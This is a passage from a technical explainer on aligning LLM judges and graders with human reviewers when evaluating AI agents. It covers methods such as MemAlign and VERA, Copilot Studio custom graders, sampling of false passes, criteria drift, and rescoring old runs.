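In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues at Databricks tested MemAlign on an agent that writes data-analysis notebooks. Databricks develops both MemAlign and the agent. Nine judges each scored 50 notebooks on one criterion from 1 to 3, and experts scored the same notebooks and explained their scores. The researchers split the notebooks into four groups and graded each group with judges corrected on the other three, so no judge was corrected with expert scores for the notebooks it graded.

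| Criterion | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 |
| Model use | 0.562 | 0.125 |
| Missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 |
| Data exploration | 0.407 | 0.537 |

The improvement was statistically significant for only three of the nine criteria, those in the first three rows. Four of the other judges already had errors of 0.10 or less, which left little to correct. The data exploration judge became slightly worse, though chance could explain the change. The experts disagreed most on that criterion, so their corrections may have been inconsistent.

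When the same study tested guidelines without stored examples, the gain on missing data disappeared, and the error on a criterion that had been graded almost perfectly rose from 0.062 to 0.396. New instructions can therefore make an accurate judge worse, which is a good reason to change only the judges that disagree with people.

A smaller study had a more modest result. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist and colleagues, 2026) had five experts score 30 of an agent's answers on four criteria. The study added 20 of the scored answers to the judge's prompt and tested the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the other 10. The judge's agreement with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, with half credit given for a score one step away. The test had only 40 scores, so this gain amounts to five scores moving one step closer to the experts'.

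The judge was too strict about completeness and scored lower than the experts in all seven cases where they differed. With the examples in its prompt, five such cases remained. The published averages imply that this count covers all 30 answers, including the 20 whose correct scores were in the prompt. In several of the original seven cases, the judge marked an answer down for omitting a column listed in the written requirements, but the experts considered the answer complete without it. If the experts don't need the column, removing it from the requirements would probably work better than adding examples that contradict them.

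Ratings of the agent's answers can also improve a grader. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from fewer than 100 ratings, such as users' thumbs up or down. A language model generates criteria that might explain the ratings, and a statistical model gives more weight to the criteria that best predict the ratings. For product descriptions, with Qwen3 32B as the judge, the method raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.27 to 0.38. Over five tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.38, which is too low for grading individual answers. The method seems more useful for finding out what users care about.

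A team with thousands of human ratings can train a judge on them. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, 2026) used 9,615 chatbot replies that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. They left the model itself unchanged and trained 32 vectors that the software places before the prompt. On 1,941 other replies, agreement with people improved for all four models on all three criteria. One of the models, the small open Qwen 3.5 9B, agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did.

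However, some of the untrained judges were easy to improve. Llama 3.1 8B had partly reversed the toxicity scale, so its agreement was −0.54, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Giving it the longer guidelines written for the human raters raised this to 0.64 without any training. Training still worked better, but the guidelines are worth trying first because they take almost no effort to add. The gains from training carried over only partly to another toxicity dataset, where the best trained judge's agreement was 0.62.

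Databricks recommends at least 10 corrected cases for MemAlign, and preferably 50 to 100, with at least 30% of them negative. *Align LLM judges with human feedback* claims 30% to 50% better agreement with people but gives no sample sizes for that figure. It also includes code for comparing the old and new judges, and that comparison is a more reliable basis than the claimed figure for deciding whether to switch. MemAlign doesn't support judges that grade whole conversations.

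### When later cases are different

A judge corrected on old cases can do worse on new ones. In *VERA*, Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026) tested this at Amazon with a judge that sorts cases into critical and non-critical. They first trained it on about 65,000 cases that people had checked, then updated it with four later batches. The table shows how the smaller of their two models scored on 894 later cases. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

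| Judge | Critical cases caught | Combined score (F1) | Share of "critical" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 65.7% | 58.8% | 53% |
| Ordinary retraining | 57.6% | 64.0% | 72% |
| VERA | 72.7% | 66.1% | 61% |

After ordinary retraining, the judge raised fewer false alarms but missed more critical cases. Its combined score rose, so that score alone would have suggested an improvement. VERA uses the model's internal activity to estimate which verdicts are unreliable, and corrects mistakes among them more strongly. It also mixes in older cases and discourages large changes to the model. The pattern was the same for the larger model, which caught 70.7% of critical cases without updates, 65.7% after ordinary retraining and 75.8% with VERA.

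Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, had GPT-5.4 nano score 500 chatbot replies in sequence, while software used the human scores so far to revise the judge's prompt at six points. After reply 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad replies. One revision method rewrote the scoring rubric. Compared with the original prompt, in one type of sequence, this method's error was 58% lower just before the change, 12% higher just after it and 25% lower by the end.

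Revising the prompt whenever recent errors became large worked better than revising it on a fixed schedule, and reduced the method's overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale. But in this experiment the software immediately received a reliable human score for every reply. Real feedback is slower and covers far fewer cases, so a team may take longer to notice large errors.

### Writing a custom grader

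Copilot Studio users can't be sure when a thumbs down will affect a built-in grader, but they can write a custom grader and change it themselves. A custom grader's pass and fail labels must cover every possible response without overlapping.

Microsoft's *Agent evaluations measure quality. Graders define it* gives an example of a grader for an HR agent that must describe procedures without offering advice. The passing label is "compliant", and the failing labels are "speculative", "advisory framing", "privacy violation" and "unprofessional tone". When a response breaks several rules, the grader should pick the most serious one, in the order privacy, speculation, advice. The order omits tone, so the label for a rude, speculative response is unclear, although it fails either way.

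A more serious ambiguity affects answer A, which ends with "File the request in the HR portal thirty days or more ahead." Microsoft's example of forbidden advice is "You should immediately file a formal complaint". A judge could reasonably treat both sentences as advice and fail A. The team could prevent this by adding, "Explaining how to use an official procedure is not advice." The team should then retest the grader on answers that do give forbidden advice.

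The figure of over 98% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from the same post and covers 540 conversations, three agents and ten custom graders with clear instructions and labels. Microsoft doesn't report the accuracy of graders with unclear instructions or labels, so we can't tell from this figure how much clear writing helps. It also doesn't report what share of the conversations deserved to fail, who decided the right verdicts, or whether the mistakes were mostly false passes or false fails.

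These omissions make a large difference. If each conversation had one verdict, ten mistakes would give an accuracy of 98.1%. If all ten were false passes and half of the conversations were bad, the graders would have caught 260 of the 270 bad ones, or 96%. If only 5% of the conversations were bad, they would have caught 17 of 27, or 63%. If there were ten graders, each would have had an average of only 54 conversations, too few to measure any one grader's accuracy precisely.

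Microsoft sensibly advises teams to revise and retest a custom grader before relying on it. If Microsoft revised its own ten graders using the same 540 conversations, though, their accuracy on new conversations would probably be lower than the reported figure. That figure is encouraging, but a team still needs to measure its own grader's accuracy on answers it didn't use to write the grader's instructions.

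### Why false passes go unreported

People tend to report the verdicts that surprise them. A developer who thinks the agent works will look closely at a fail, especially if it delays a release, but has little reason to check a pass. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, where nine practitioners used a tool for building graders that showed them the verdicts on 100 outputs. One checked the outputs row by row, while the other eight typically looked for the fails.

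In the two-by-two table from the first section, the grader makes eight false fails and six false passes on 100 answers. A team that reads only the 22 fails will find all the false fails and none of the false passes. Suppose the team then makes the grader more lenient, and it passes all 80 good answers but also 10 of the 20 bad ones. At the next review, the team finds that all ten fails are correct. The grader now looks perfect to the reviewers, although it misses half of the bad answers and reports a pass rate of 90% when the true rate is 80%.

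The remedy is to review a random sample of passes. If the team reads 30 of the original 78 passes, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six false passes. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) checked a mathematics judge by drawing 100 of its verdicts at random, and people agreed with more than 95% of them. Sampling passes and fails separately is more useful, because a single overall figure doesn't show whether the judge's errors are mostly false passes or false fails.

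Separate samples can also give fair estimates of both error rates, if the team scales the results up to the full numbers of passes and fails. Suppose a grader passes 780 of 1,000 answers and fails 220. The team reads 100 random passes and finds 8 bad ones, then reads 50 random fails and finds 18 good ones. Across all 1,000 answers, that implies about 62 false passes and 79 false fails. The true pass rate is therefore about 80%, sensitivity is about 90% and specificity is about 69%. These estimates need confidence intervals, like those from any other calibration sample.

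Employees' ratings of live answers can also help find some false passes. Someone should read any answer that the grader passed and an employee gave a thumbs down. But an employee who doesn't know the policy may be pleased with answer C's 26 weeks, so these ratings can't replace the random sample.

Reviewers should also check the judge's explanation, because a correct verdict can rest on a false reason. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models that review hardware designs for bugs. A model that rejects most designs will reject most of the faulty ones, even if it hasn't found the faults. Llama 3.3 70B identified the defect in only 41% of the faulty designs. If the HR judge fails answer C for "not mentioning the HR portal", the verdict is right but the reason is false. A single thumbs up would mark both as correct, so the feedback form needs separate ratings for the verdict and the explanation.

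### When reviewers disagree or change their minds

Corrections can help only as far as the reviewers agree on what is right. In the drug-discovery study, the five experts agreed fairly well on completeness (kappa 0.63), but hardly at all on the other three criteria (0.12 to 0.27). One expert marked 1 of the 30 answers as falling short of the requested scope, and another marked 13. The first expert's corrections would make a judge more lenient, and the second's would make it stricter.

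The choice of standard can change which judge ranks best. In the tool-calling study by Verma and colleagues, a person corrected the rule-based program's marks on 35 of 120 difficult records. QwQ-32B was the best judge when measured against the program's marks, but fourth when measured against the corrected ones. The team should settle such differences between standards before changing the judge, or the judge will get contradictory instructions.

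Reviewers also change their own standards, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Their participants graded outputs from a model that extracted names from tweets. Two at first failed any output containing something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entries were proper nouns. Others discovered new kinds of mistakes and wanted to add criteria for them. One participant failed an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

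The researchers conclude that people can't fully define their criteria before seeing the answers. This challenges the usual advice to write clear instructions first, including Microsoft's advice for custom graders. Clear instructions are still necessary, but the team may have to write them after reading some answers. Yan built an app, described in *AlignEval*, that has users label answers as pass or fail before they define the criteria.

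A reviewer checking the HR assistant might at first accept answer D's sentence about the manager because it sounds harmless. After seeing several other invented requirements, the reviewer might decide to fail every answer that contains one. The team should then relabel the earlier answers by the new rule and remove corrections based on the old one. Otherwise the judge's prompt could include D as an example of a pass alongside an instruction to fail it.

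The study had only nine participants, who all briefly used an unfamiliar tool, so it can't show how long criteria keep changing. The criteria may settle after a few dozen answers on a narrow topic such as leave. A new policy or type of question could make them change again.

### Checking that a correction worked

A judge can learn to handle the corrected cases without improving on others, so its score on those cases is a poor guide to how it will do on new answers. In Databricks' tests, MemAlign often exceeded 90% accuracy on the cases it had learned from, while the three competing methods often stayed between 70% and 90%. On new cases, MemAlign was clearly better than the other methods on only one of the five types of task and about equal on the rest.

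Adding a judge's mistakes to its prompt can raise its score on the answers they came from without making it more accurate on others. Suppose a judge is right on 40 of 50 labelled answers, or 80%, and the team puts five of the ten mistakes into the prompt as examples. If the judge now gets those five right and nothing else changes, its accuracy on the 50 answers rises to 90%, even though it grades other answers no better. Leaving the five out of the calculation doesn't solve this, because the judge was already right on 40 of the other 45, or 89%, before the change. The team needs to run both versions of the judge on a separate set of labelled answers.

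If the team keeps revising the judge until it does well on this set, the judge becomes fitted to that set too, so the team should save a few unused answers for the final check. *Judge Alignment*, part of the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, describes a chart of kappa for each version of the judge's prompt, which shows whether a revision lowered agreement. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025) announced a feature for bringing a judge's scores closer to human ones, after customers complained that the two often differed.

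### Comparing runs after the grader changes

Improving a grader makes old pass rates harder to compare with new ones. Suppose an agent passed 78% of its test cases last month. The team then improves both the agent and the grader, and the agent passes 84% on the next run. The six-point rise could come from either change. Copilot Studio can compare two runs of the same test set, with arrows marking the cases that changed from fail to pass or from pass to fail. After a change to the grader, an arrow may appear even if the agent gave the same answer.

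The solution is to grade the old answers again with the new grader. If last month's answers now get 82%, the grader accounts for four points of the rise and the agent for two. Identical runs can also differ by a few points, so a two-point gain would be weak evidence that the agent had improved.

A team can rescore old answers only if it has kept them. Copilot Studio stores test results for 89 days, but the team can export them to a file with the questions, expected answers, agent's answers, verdicts and explanations. The file's listed contents don't include the grader's version number or the documents that the agent retrieved, so the team would have to save the documents separately to recheck groundedness.

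Repeating a test in Copilot Studio produces new answers instead of rescoring the old ones. A team could export the old answers and rescore them with its own judge. A team that relies on a built-in grader could keep the older version of the agent and test both versions on the same day, so that the same grader probably scores both.

A team that controls its judge should store each result with the judge's model, instructions, examples and pass mark. Databricks, for example, instructs users to save a corrected judge under a new name, with the date and the number of cases used. The team can then still run the old judge if the new one is worse.
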